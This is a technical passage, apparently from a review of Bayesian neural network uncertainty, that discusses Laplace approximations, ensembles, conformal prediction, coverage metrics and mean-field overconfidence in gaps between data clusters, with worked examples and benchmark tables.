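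*laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Laplace approximations, cites this work as showing that some uncertainty in the weights fixes overconfidence in classifiers. The theorems guarantee much less. If the last layer has 100 weights with means of 0.5 and the smallest variance is 0.01, the bound is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ below 1. The actual ceiling may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their later work on infinitely many ReLU features, where the variance grows fast enough for predictions to become completely uncertain.

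Neither theorem requires the Gaussian to be a posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried giving every last-layer weight the same variance, regardless of the data. Confidence still levelled off below 1 far from the training data, but nearby it no longer reflected where the data were. Any spread in the weights produces a ceiling, but the data are needed to determine where the network should remain confident.

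### The Laplace approximation

All the Bayesian networks in their main tests used the Laplace approximation, apart from one comparison with Gaussian processes. None used variational training. The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already been trained, puts the mean of the Gaussian at the MAP estimate, and sets the covariance to

Σ = (H + I/s²)⁻¹,

where s is the prior standard deviation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(D | w) at the MAP estimate. For a single weight, this is the same formula as for mean-field training, 1/τ² = 1/s² + c, except that the curvature c comes from one point instead of an average over q.

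The method needs no retraining. With two classes, it also doesn't affect accuracy, because the divisor in z(x) is always positive, so z has the same sign as the original score and the predicted class stays the same.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that increasing s lowers the confidence, but only to a limit that depends on H. In the example, a training input x adds x²p(1 − p) to H for the slope, where p is the predicted probability at x. A hundred training examples at x = 3 add about 6. Even with an infinitely wide prior, the variance of the slope is only about 1/6, which puts the ceiling at 0.9996.

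A larger s also lowers confidence near the training data, so choosing s is a compromise. Choosing it by the likelihood of validation data alone would not account for distant inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose a value that gave both a high likelihood on validation images and spread-out class probabilities on images of uniform noise. The noise images affect the width of the network's uncertainty but not its weights.

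*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the Laplace approximation is known for severe underfitting, which matters near the data. The paper describes a version that also uses the linear approximation of the network to make predictions, because the usual way of estimating H already treats the network as linear in its weights. Drawing weights from the resulting Gaussian and running the original network is therefore inconsistent. A Laplace approximation of the last layer avoids this mismatch.

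### Tests on scaled noise

For the two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes in each data set that were hardest to tell apart. They multiplied 2,000 images of uniform noise by 100 to put them far outside the range of real pixel values. They applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer only. The table gives mean confidence in percent, where 50% is complete uncertainty.

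| Two-class task | Real images, MAP | Real images, Laplace | Scaled noise, MAP | Scaled noise, temperature scaling | Scaled noise, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 50.6 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

On the CIFAR-10 task, the Laplace approximation lowered confidence on scaled noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, while temperature scaling barely changed it. The Laplace approximation also lowered confidence on real test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%, without changing the predicted classes. The result on noise was near-perfect partly because the noise images were scaled versions of the kind used to choose s. The MNIST network remained 67.5% confident despite this tuning, so tuning on noise doesn't always bring the ceiling close to one half.

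The theorems cover only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested classifiers with more, using noise multiplied by 2,000. They compared the last-layer method with two Laplace approximations over all the layers. One treats every weight as independent, and the other allows correlations between weights within a layer.

| Training set | MAP | Last layer | All layers, independent | All layers, correlated | Complete uncertainty |
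|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 10 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 1 |

The ten-class MNIST network with a Bayesian last layer was still 99.9% confident on scaled noise, almost exactly as confident as the original network. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the variances in its Gaussian may have been too small, perhaps because of the architecture or the training procedure. On the other three data sets, the last-layer method was much less confident than either method that treats all the weights as random. It was also much faster than those methods, taking 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with between 100 and 151 for them and 1.2 for the original network.

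In these larger tasks, confidence on real images fell less, and the drop was often useful. The last-layer method lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 images from 97.1% to 92.8%. Its calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell on three of the four data sets and hardly changed on MNIST. The all-layer method with independent weights lowered confidence on real MNIST digits from 99.2% to 84.5%, and its calibration error more than doubled.

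### Between the data and the far limit

A ceiling on confidence very far from the data does not prevent overconfidence at moderate distances. Kristiadi and colleagues also searched for noise images within the normal pixel range that made the original network as confident as possible. The CIFAR-10 network was 100% confident on these images, and the three Laplace approximations only reduced its confidence to between 99.2% and 99.7%.

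Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, acknowledge that the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite distance from the training data. They compared a Laplace approximation, variational inference, an ensemble, and an ordinary network trained on additional outlier images. All four had similar accuracy and confidence on real test images, but only the network trained on outliers had low confidence on uniform noise. They attribute the difference to the outliers in training, not to any general advantage of a single set of weights.

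That comparison includes variational networks but doesn't test the ceiling on their confidence. The theorems hold for any Gaussian with positive variances, including a mean-field one, but the height of the ceiling depends on the standard deviations that training produces. If the slope in the example had a standard deviation of 0.032, like the well-determined weight in the section on variational training, the ceiling would be indistinguishable from 1.

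Training on artificial inputs and keeping a distribution over the weights can complement each other. In a two-dimensional example from the 2021 paper, the artificial inputs filled a square around the data. An ordinary network trained on them was suitably uncertain near the data but overconfident far outside the square. Adding a Laplace approximation reduced the overconfidence there.

Kristiadi and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2020 with networks trained by the stronger noise method of Hein and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 network was 100% confident on noise multiplied by 2,000, and a Laplace approximation of its last layer reduced this to 16.0%. The same approximation reduced the CIFAR-100 network's confidence from 99.3% to 5.4%, but the MNIST network's confidence stayed at 100%.

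## Regression tests beyond the edge of the data

A regression network with a single input is easy to test outside its training range. One trains it on a limited interval and plots its predictions against the true curve on a wider one. These tests are small, but they show directly whether the uncertainty band widens outside the training interval and how its width compares with the error.

### A curve with noise in the input

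Blundell and colleagues included a test of this kind in the paper that introduced Bayes by Backprop. They generated data from

y = x + 0.3 sin(2π(x + ε)) + 0.3 sin(4π(x + ε)) + ε,

with Gaussian noise ε ~ N(0, 0.02). They fitted an ordinary network and a variational one, and plotted each network's median prediction and interquartile range, the band that contains the middle half of the predicted outputs. Where there were no data, the ordinary network's variance fell to zero, although many continuations of the curve were possible. The variational network's band spread out.

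Maximum likelihood doesn't generally narrow the band outside the data. A constant σ would have kept the band equally wide everywhere, and a learned variance could just as well have grown. Blundell and colleagues tested one data set, gave no network size or prior for it, and reported no score for predictions outside the data. Their plot is good evidence that a variational band can widen where an ordinary one doesn't, but not that the variational band was wide enough.

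In this test, the input x and the noise ε appear only as the sum x + ε, so each measurement is the exact value of the curve at a slightly shifted input. The scatter in y is therefore large where the curve is steep and almost zero where it is flat. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.02, the scatter has a standard deviation of about 0.13 at x = 0 and nearly vanishes around x = 0.17, so no single noise level fits both places.

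Toure and Stephens (2026) repeated the test in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* and reported the settings. They drew 1,024 inputs evenly between −0.1 and 0.6, and used networks with two hidden layers of 100 tanh units and a fixed noise level of 0.02. The prior on each weight was a mixture of two Gaussians, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other much narrower. They compared an ordinary mean-field network with a "low-rank" one, in which the weights between the two hidden layers vary together because they are products of a smaller number of random factors. They didn't include a maximum likelihood network.

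The table gives the median interquartile range of the predicted curve over 100 draws of the weights, without noise, and the root-mean-square error on test data.

| Network | Width inside | Width outside | Ratio | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.0254 | 0.0483 | 1.90 | 0.495 |
| Low-rank | 0.0467 | 0.0940 | 2.01 | 0.503 |

Here "inside" means inputs from 0.1 to 0.6 and "outside" means inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. The regions overlap, and the outside region starts before the training data end. The overlap is a tenth of the outside region, so it probably changes the ratio little.

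The size of the errors is a more serious problem. The test inputs ran from −0.25 to 0.85, and about 64% of them were within the training range. The scatter there averages about 0.07, so if the mean-field network fitted the curve well inside the range, nearly all of its test error came from the other 36%. The typical error on those inputs would then be about 0.82. The mean-field band outside the range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.036, or 0.041 with noise included, so a typical error would be about 20 standard deviations. The band roughly doubled in width outside the range, while the errors would have grown more than tenfold. If the network instead fitted badly inside the range, its band was far too narrow there as well.

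The training objective may be partly responsible. Toure and Stephens multiplied the complexity cost by 0.0001/N, where N is the number of training examples. In their image experiments they used 1/N, which matches the ELBO when the loss is an average over examples. If the regression test used the same kind of loss, the data counted 10,000 times too much relative to the prior. This would multiply c by 10,000 in the formula 1/τ² = 1/s² + c, making the spread of a well-determined weight 100 times too small at the optimum. The test is therefore weak evidence about what a variational network trained on the actual ELBO would do.

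### Different approximations and different units

*Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, compares four approximating distributions on 5,000 noisy measurements of a one-dimensional curve. The four are dropout, a variant of dropout that multiplies units by Gaussian noise instead of switching them off, independent Gaussians, and a mixture of two Gaussians. The networks had four hidden layers of 1,024 units, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 for the weights, and a noise level fixed at its true value of about 0.32.

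The band widened far from the data under all four distributions with ReLU units, but under none of them with tanh or sigmoid units. Widening therefore depended more on the type of unit than on the type of approximation, as one would expect because tanh units level off. The evidence again consists of plots, with no score outside the data.

In the last two methods, Gal saved parameters by giving all the weights in a layer the same standard deviation. A weight that the data left undetermined therefore could not have a wider spread than the others in its layer, though it could in ordinary mean-field inference. The ReLU bands still widened, because differences in slope change the output more at distant inputs.

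The two Gaussian methods fitted the data less closely than dropout did, except with 128 units per layer. When using dropout, Gal never dropped the input, because with a single input and a dropout rate of one half, half of all draws would not depend on x.

The thesis also compares the carbon dioxide forecasts described earlier with those of a GP whose covariance function assumed little more than that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Like the networks, the GP missed the seasonal cycle, and its band widened. Gal notes that a GP with a suitable covariance function would continue the cycle correctly. A wide band is useful when nobody knows how the curve continues, but it is much better to use the knowledge that the cycle repeats every year.

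### Scores and references

Another common test curve is a cubic. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew 20 inputs uniformly between −4 and 4 and set y = x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. They fitted networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units using ordinary backpropagation, Graves's variational method and their own probabilistic backpropagation, and compared the results with a reference of 30,000 HMC draws. Probabilistic backpropagation passes means and variances through the network and updates the weight distributions one example at a time.

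Judging by the plots, the variational method's predictions were much further from HMC's than those of the other two methods. Probabilistic backpropagation also gives every weight an independent Gaussian, so the distribution family can't be the whole explanation. On larger data sets, Hernández-Lobato and Adams blamed the variational method's poor results on noise in its estimates of the objective. In this test, the method also made only 40 passes through 20 data points, which is very little training. A variational band can therefore be wrong because training stopped far from the best approximation. Ordinary backpropagation has no model term, so its closeness to HMC presumably comes from the fitted curve rather than the band.

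Fiedler and Lucia's simulation, described in the section on spread in the weights, is one of the few to score a variational network on test data that extend beyond the training range. The two outputs had noise levels of 0.05 and 0.2, which the networks had to estimate. The variational network had a prior variance of 0.5 for all weights before the last layer and learned the last layer's prior variance from the data.

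Fiedler and Lucia attribute the higher test score of their tuned Bayesian last layer to better uncertainty in extrapolation. The training scores suggest a different explanation, because the last layer already had most of its lead on the training data. From training to test data, its score fell by 2.24 and the variational network's fell by 2.30.

### Ensembles of maximum likelihood networks

Networks can disagree outside the data without any Bayesian training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks separately and combining their predictions. Their standard recipe is:

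1. Give each of five networks a mean output and a variance output, and start each from different random weights.
2. Train each network on all the data by maximum likelihood, with the examples in a different random order.
3. Treat the five predictions as equally probable. The combined variance is the average of the five predicted variances plus the variance of the five means.

This is the same split into a noise term and a model term as for a Bayesian network, except that separate training runs replace draws from a posterior. An optional step adds training inputs altered slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

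Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the recipe on the cubic data. The weakest version used a common shortcut, which trains five networks on squared error and measures uncertainty only by the spread of their predictions. A single network with a learned variance did better, and an ensemble of five such networks did better still, especially farther from the data. They judged this from plots too. They also compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on ten standard data sets, and the ensembles had a similar or better likelihood. But they split those data at random, so most test points resembled the training data.

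Suppose three separate runs of maximum likelihood training produce the three networks from the first section. Each network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = 10, but the ensemble of all three gives 1.64, the same value as when they made up a posterior. The ensemble reaches this value without a prior, so a single network's predicted uncertainty fails to widen because training keeps only one set of weights, not because it uses the likelihood.

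An ensemble's predictions spread out only if separate training runs end at different functions. A straight line fitted by maximum likelihood has a single best solution, so five runs give the same line and the model term is zero everywhere. In the earlier example with 21 measurements, the Bayesian line had a standard deviation of 0.36 at x = 10, excluding noise. Fitting each line to a random resample of the data, a method called bagging, could give a similar spread. For neural networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Particle physicists use a similar method, however. The NNPDF collaboration estimates the distribution of quarks and gluons inside the proton by training each network on a different random replica of the data, as Haußmann and colleagues describe.

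The networks in an ensemble can also end up too similar. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared ten methods with HMC in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*. Their ensembles gave good uncertainty estimates when the members differed and poor ones when training led them to nearly the same function. Repulsive ensembles address this by penalizing members for giving similar outputs. In the version Haußmann and colleagues describe, the penalty compares outputs on batches of training data, so it pushes the networks apart where there are data. How much they disagree at x = 10 still depends on how they extrapolate.

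Ensembles and Bayesian networks can respond differently to more data. A Bayesian average weights each function by how plausible it is given the data, so with enough data it settles on the best function the model contains, even if that function is wrong. This happened with the straight line fitted to sin x, whose band shrank as measurements accumulated while the error stayed the same. An ensemble weights its members equally however much data there is. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect this to help when the true function lies outside the model, but the networks can still agree on a wrong extrapolation.

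### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts the width of a band so that it contains the intended share of new outcomes. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. The simplest version uses a trained network and, say, 99 examples held out from training. The 95th smallest of the network's absolute errors on these examples is the half-width q, and the band is f(x) ± q.

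If a new example comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which puts the outcome inside the band. This holds even if the network is poor, though q is then large.

For the network in the small case, q would be about 0.2, because its errors between −1 and 1 are mostly measurement scatter. At x = 10 the method would predict 19 ± 0.2, although the true value is 100. The ranking argument doesn't apply there because an input of 10 doesn't come from the same source as the 99 held-out inputs. Dividing each error by a learned σ(x), then multiplying q by σ(x) at prediction time, makes the band's width vary with x, but outside the data that width is only as reliable as σ(x). Haußmann and colleagues state that conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for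 data from the same distribution, but doesn't guarantee coverage at a particular input or sensible behaviour in extrapolation.

They also compared a conformal band around a neural network with a GP, a mean-field variational network and a repulsive ensemble. They trained all four on a finite range of a one-dimensional curve and plotted 95% intervals over a wider range. They don't state the function or the noise level.

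Within the training range, all four methods had close to the right coverage, and errors divided by the predicted standard deviation had a spread close to 1. When the test set included points outside that range, coverage differed clearly from the nominal level for every method, and the scaled errors spread out. The researchers conclude that none of the four gives fully reliable uncertainty estimates in extrapolation.

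This is the most direct evidence in this section against treating a widening variational band as a solution. It doesn't show which method comes closest, because the second set of scores pools points from inside and outside the range. The ranking would also depend on the true function. A GP would have an advantage if that function resembled typical draws from its prior, and a different function could favour one of the networks.

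### What to measure outside the range

Coverage is the natural first measure, but researchers average it in several ways. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, distinguish three:

- Prediction-interval coverage is the share of test outcomes inside the band for one trained model.
- Marginal coverage also averages over many possible training sets.
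- Conditional coverage fixes the input and asks how often, over many training sets, the band there contains the outcome.

Tests of extrapolation need to measure conditional coverage, since the other two average over inputs. This requires many training sets and new outcomes at the same input, so it is practical mainly in simulations. Staber and Da Veiga generated 500 training sets for each of their problems and don't recommend the procedure for practical use. With real data, one can instead group test points by how far outside the training range they lie.

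For the straight line fitted to sin x, coverage falls quickly with distance from the data. A 95% band contains the outcome about 92% of the time at x = 1, about 16% at x = 1.5, and practically never at x = 2. The average coverage therefore depends almost entirely on how far the test range extends.

| Test inputs spread evenly over | Average coverage outside −1 to 1 | Average coverage of all test points |
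|---|---|---|
| −1.1 to 1.1 | 90% | 94% |
| −2 to 2 | 32% | 63% |
| −10 to 10 | 4% | 13% |

The model and its band are the same in all three rows. If the true function had been a straight line, coverage would have been about 95% in every cell. A good test therefore measures coverage at several distances and for several functions that look alike inside the training range but differ outside it.

Distance from the training data is harder to define with many inputs. Fiedler and Lucia suggest measuring the degree of extrapolation with their formula for the variance of a Bayesian last layer, divided by the noise variance. This measure can't independently check the band, because an input would also count as close to the training data if the features failed to distinguish it from that data.

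Tests should also report the log-likelihood outside the range, since coverage doesn't penalise bands that are too wide. A few distant misses can dominate the average log-likelihood, which is another reason to report it by distance. Log-likelihood also measures agreement with the test data, not with the exact posterior. In an example from Yao and colleagues, probabilistic backpropagation had the same mean prediction as HMC but a much narrower band in a region without data. Its log-likelihood was higher than that of HMC (−0.25 against −0.42), even though it approximated the posterior less well, because the true curve happened to lie close to the mean. Judging the approximation requires comparing its predictions directly with those of HMC, as Staber and Da Veiga do by measuring the distance between the two distributions of predicted functions.

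The ratio of a band's width outside the training range to its width inside can be computed without outcomes, so it can't show whether the band is wide enough. It also depends on whether the width includes noise. For the straight line, the standard deviation at x = 10 is 3.7 times that at x = 0 with noise and 16.5 times without it. Including the assumed noise lowers the ratio for Toure and Stephens's mean-field network from 1.90 to about 1.5. The ratio is informative when compared with the ratio of outside to inside error, which was above ten for that network if it fitted well inside the training range.

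Average width can mislead in the same way. Yao and colleagues ran another test on a curve with very few data in the middle. The 95% intervals of a mean-field network were nearly as wide on average as those of HMC (1.67 against 1.79), but they contained only 46% of the test outcomes, compared with 86% for HMC. The mean-field network's predictions were also much less accurate.

Some applications need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty, for example to decide which predictions a person should check. A method can rank inputs well even if its intervals are badly wrong. Toure and Stephens trained networks to forecast air pollution in Beijing and then gave them data from Guangzhou, whose different climate makes the inputs different in kind, not simply beyond the edge of the training data. An ensemble of five networks gave a random Guangzhou input a higher uncertainty than a random Beijing input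 73% of the time, but its intervals contained only 31% of the Beijing outcomes. The mean-field network ranked the Guangzhou input higher 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, but its intervals contained 79% of the Beijing outcomes.

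## Gaps between clusters of data, where mean-field networks stay too certain

A mean-field network's uncertainty band can widen beyond the edge of the data but stay narrow in a gap between two clusters. In the short paper that named in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues fitted networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units to simulated noisy measurements of a sine curve in two separate clusters. The mean-field band was about as narrow between the clusters as at them. HMC, with the same network and prior, gave a band that was narrow at the clusters and wider between them, so the mean-field approximation, not the model, caused the narrow band in the gap. A variational Gaussian with correlations between all the weights also gave a wider band in the gap, although it was slightly too uncertain at the data.

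They then compared three ReLU networks to narrow down the cause. The first had independent Gaussians on all its weights. The second had them only on the output weights, with the incoming weights fixed by maximum likelihood. The third also had fixed incoming weights, but its output weights had the exact posterior from Bayesian linear regression, including correlations. Only the third network, with its correlated output weights, became more uncertain in the gap.

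### A limit on the variance between two points

In a longer paper, Foong and colleagues proved that this failure is unavoidable in some simple cases. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an independent Gaussian on every weight. For a point r on the line segment between inputs p and q,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q),

where the variances exclude noise. The theorem covers two kinds of segment:

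- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- The segment runs parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and r is closer to the plane than p and q are.

With a single input, both conditions mean that p and q are on opposite sides of zero and r is closer to zero than either. Suppose the data lie between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, and the standard deviation without noise is 0.03 at −0.5 and at 0.5. The standard deviation at 0 can be at most 0.042. With noise of 0.1 included, the standard deviation is 0.104 at the edges of the gap and at most 0.109 in the middle.

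The limit comes from the family of distributions, so a different prior, objective or optimiser can't remove it. But it also depends on where zero is. Adding 3 to every input moves the gap to between 2.5 and 3.5, where the theorem doesn't apply. People usually centre their inputs before training, though, which tends to put zero between two clusters of similar size. Foong and colleagues also tested lines between randomly placed clusters in five dimensions. The theorem wouldn't cover most of these lines, but the one-layer mean-field networks were still often more confident between the clusters than at them.

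The result is stronger for Monte Carlo dropout. If the network has one hidden layer and dropout is not applied to the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input. The variance at any point on any line segment is therefore no larger than the higher of the variances at its two ends.

Gal avoided dropping inputs as well, because some draws then ignore the input. Dropping them also causes a different problem in networks of any depth. For one input variable and a dropout rate of p, Foong and colleagues show that if the standard deviation is below ε at two inputs, the mean predictions there differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). With ε = 0.1, this limit is 1.26 for p = 0.05 and 0.4 for p = 0.5. Such a network therefore can't be both confident and accurate at two inputs where the true values are far apart.

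### Why independent weights can't produce a bulge

In a gap, the band should be wide in the middle and narrow on both sides. Three ReLU units are enough to build a function with this shape:

t(x) = max(0, x + 0.5) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5).

This "tent" is zero up to x = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 0.5 and stays there. If we multiply it by a random number h with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the network is uncertain in the gap and certain at the data. The three output weights are then h, −2h and h, so they must vary together. The table shows the result if they keep the same standard deviations (1, 2 and 1) but vary independently.

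| Input | Standard deviation with linked weights | Standard deviation with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.55 |

Independent weights produce the correct spread in the gap but fit the right-hand cluster badly. Reducing the standard deviation at x = 1 to 0.03 requires shrinking all three spreads by a factor of 85, which leaves a standard deviation of only 0.006 at x = 0.

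The proof generalises this. Let aᵢ be the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ its output weight and b the output bias. If the incoming weights are fixed and the output weights are independent, then

Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ)² + Var(b).

Each squared term is zero on one side of the unit's kink and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so it can't bulge in the middle. Correlated weights would add terms of the form Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) max(0, aᵢ) max(0, aⱼ), which can be negative. These terms cancel the variance of the tent at the data. For dropout, the proof is complete here because dropout keeps the incoming weights fixed.

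In a mean-field network the incoming weights vary too, and the law of total variance adds

Σᵢ (mean of wᵢ)² Var(max(0, aᵢ)).

These terms need not be convex. But if a unit's average slope is positive, the variance of its output grows as x moves right from zero and is at least as large at x as at −x, so the unit contributes no more at r than at the right endpoint. Likewise, a unit with a negative average slope contributes no more at r than at the left endpoint. Summing all the terms shows that the variance at r is at most the sum of the variances at the two endpoints. The conditions on the segment ensure that the spread of aᵢ is the same at equal distances on either side of zero, which this argument requires.

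Foong and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of kinks. Two ReLU units can connect a low point on the left to a high point on the right, and the data barely constrain where the kinks fall between the points. HMC draws put them in many different places. But moving one kink also shifts the line at the right-hand point unless the other weights change to compensate, which they can't do if they are independent.

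A convex variance can be correct. The exact posterior for a straight line has one, which is why the line with measurements only at −1 and 1 had its smallest variance at 0. To tell whether a narrow band in a gap is a failure of the approximation, we have to know how wide the band would be under the network's exact posterior.

### Two clusters and two references

Foong and colleagues compared four methods on a data set with two input variables and two clusters of points, centred near (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and a fixed noise level of 0.1. The references were Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with 250,000 draws, and the Gaussian process that the network would become at infinite width. Their predictions were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain near the origin, between the clusters, than near the data. Mean-field inference and Monte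 Carlo dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

To measure the difference, they divided the GP's standard deviation by the approximation's and called the result the overconfidence ratio. A ratio of 10 means the approximate band is ten times too narrow. They computed the ratio at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. For both approximations, it was often around 10 in the gap and somewhat below 1 at the data, where the band was too wide. Odgers and colleagues later proved a similar pattern for mean-field linear regression.

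They also checked that training didn't cause the problem in the one-layer case. They adjusted the weight distributions directly to match a target variance with a bulge in the middle, instead of maximising the ELBO. The best one-layer fits had too little variance near the origin and too much farther out, and the dropout variance was almost constant.

### Real data with the middle removed

The standard regression benchmarks from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets, don't test for this problem, because their test points are a random sample of all the data. Foong and colleagues made "gap splits" of nine of these data sets, one for each input variable. For each split, they sorted the data by that variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest.

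On seven of the nine data sets, mean-field inference did about as well as the linearised Laplace approximation, which uses correlated weights and a linear approximation of the network. The other two, Energy and Naval, gave very different results. The table shows average test log-likelihoods, where higher is better. The networks have one hidden layer unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
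|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, ReLU | −1.0 | −68 | 5.8 | −886 |
| Mean-field, ReLU | −0.8 | −42 | 6.0 | −1,962 |
| Mean-field, ReLU, two hidden layers | −0.7 | −23 | 5.9 | −1,119 |
| Variational with correlations, ReLU | −1.4 | −16 | 3.8 | −2.0 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −16 |

A score of −1,962 means that errors in the gap were typically around 60 times the predicted standard deviation. The same method scored 6.0 on the standard Naval splits, slightly better than MAP, so the failure didn't show up on the usual benchmark. Using tanh units doesn't explain the Laplace approximation's advantage, since with tanh units MAP scored −260 on the Naval gap splits and mean-field scored −385. The Energy results are less certain, because scores varied so much between splits that the standard error for the one-layer mean-field network was 24.

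The variational Gaussian with correlations avoided the worst failures but was well behind on the standard splits. Foong and colleagues suspect it was hard to optimise. The linearised Laplace approximation was the only method that did well on the standard splits without failing badly on the others. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of weights, which is manageable for 50 hidden units but not for large networks.

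A poor method can also pass this test. MAP training, which has no model uncertainty, was competitive on three of the data sets, presumably because the function there continues smoothly through the missing third. Gap splits have nevertheless become a common benchmark. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) holds out the middle third, and *ELBOing Stein* (2024) holds out only the middle tenth.

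### Choosing which points to measure

Uncertainty in gaps matters in active learning, where a model is used to choose which measurements to take next. Foong and colleagues tested this on the Naval data, which have 14 inputs and 11,934 points from a ship's propulsion plant. They first trained each model on five random points. They then added the point where the model's predictive variance was highest, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated these two steps until they had added 50 points. The table gives the root-mean-square test error, averaged over 20 runs, for added points chosen this way and for added points chosen at random. Predicting the average output everywhere would give an error of about 1.

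| Method | Choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GP | random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field | random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout | random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

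With random points, the one-layer mean-field network had an error of 0.15, close to the GP's 0.12. When each model chose its own points, the network's error rose to 0.94, barely better than predicting the average, while the GP's fell to 0.04. The network could learn the function from random points, so its choice of points must have caused the failure.

The Naval inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin, so the inner clusters are roughly "in between" the outer ones. The GP sampled points from every cluster, while the mean-field network sampled none from the clusters closest to the origin and too many from those far away. Even after 50 rounds, the mean-field network's uncertainty was lowest at the clusters it had never sampled and highest at those it had sampled heavily. Dropout kept returning to clusters it had already sampled because its uncertainty there didn't fall.

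Deeper mean-field networks chose better points, but with four layers their choices were only about as good as random ones (an error of 0.31 against 0.32). The gap between chosen and random points narrowed partly because the error with random points doubled between one layer and four.

### What a second hidden layer can represent

The theorem about p and q covers only one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers that are wide enough, both mean-field and dropout distributions can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region.

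In the mean-field construction, the first hidden layer supplies the three ramps, and a single unit in the second layer adds them up to form the tent t(x). The weights that form the tent have almost no spread, so it is nearly the same in every draw. That unit's output weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it contributes a variance of t(x)², which is 0.25 in the middle of the gap and zero at the data. This single random weight replaces the three linked weights needed before, so requiring the weights to be independent is no longer a limitation. Another second-layer unit, with an almost fixed output weight, supplies the mean.

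Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue more generally in *Liberty or Depth* that depth can replace correlations between weights. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by b, then by a₁ for one output and a₂ for another, so the overall slopes are a₁b and a₂b. Let a₁, a₂ and b be independent, with a₁ and a₂ both averaging 1 and b having a standard deviation of 0.3. The two slopes then have a covariance of 0.3² = 0.09 because they share b. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with three layers of independent weights, any two entries of the overall matrix can be correlated, and they extend part of this result to piecewise-linear networks.

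They also extend the two-layer theorem from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution at each input. They note that their proof leaves open whether the network must be extremely wide, whether the required weight distributions have a very low ELBO, and whether variational training can find them.

To test whether real posteriors become simpler with depth, they ran HMC on a small two-class problem, using networks with about 1,000 weights and one to ten hidden layers. They fitted one peak of each posterior with two Gaussians, one that included correlations between weights and one that ignored them. Ignoring the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but hardly worse in deep ones. The results for the deepest networks are less reliable, because the ReLU networks sampled by HMC were 99% accurate with one hidden layer but only 75% accurate with ten.

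They also trained small networks on the Iris flower data. In networks with two or more hidden layers, variational Gaussians with and without correlations had similar test likelihoods. They also found little difference between published results for the two kinds on large image benchmarks. These comparisons suggest that independent weights are often good enough for ordinary predictions, but provide little evidence about gaps, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

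### What training finds

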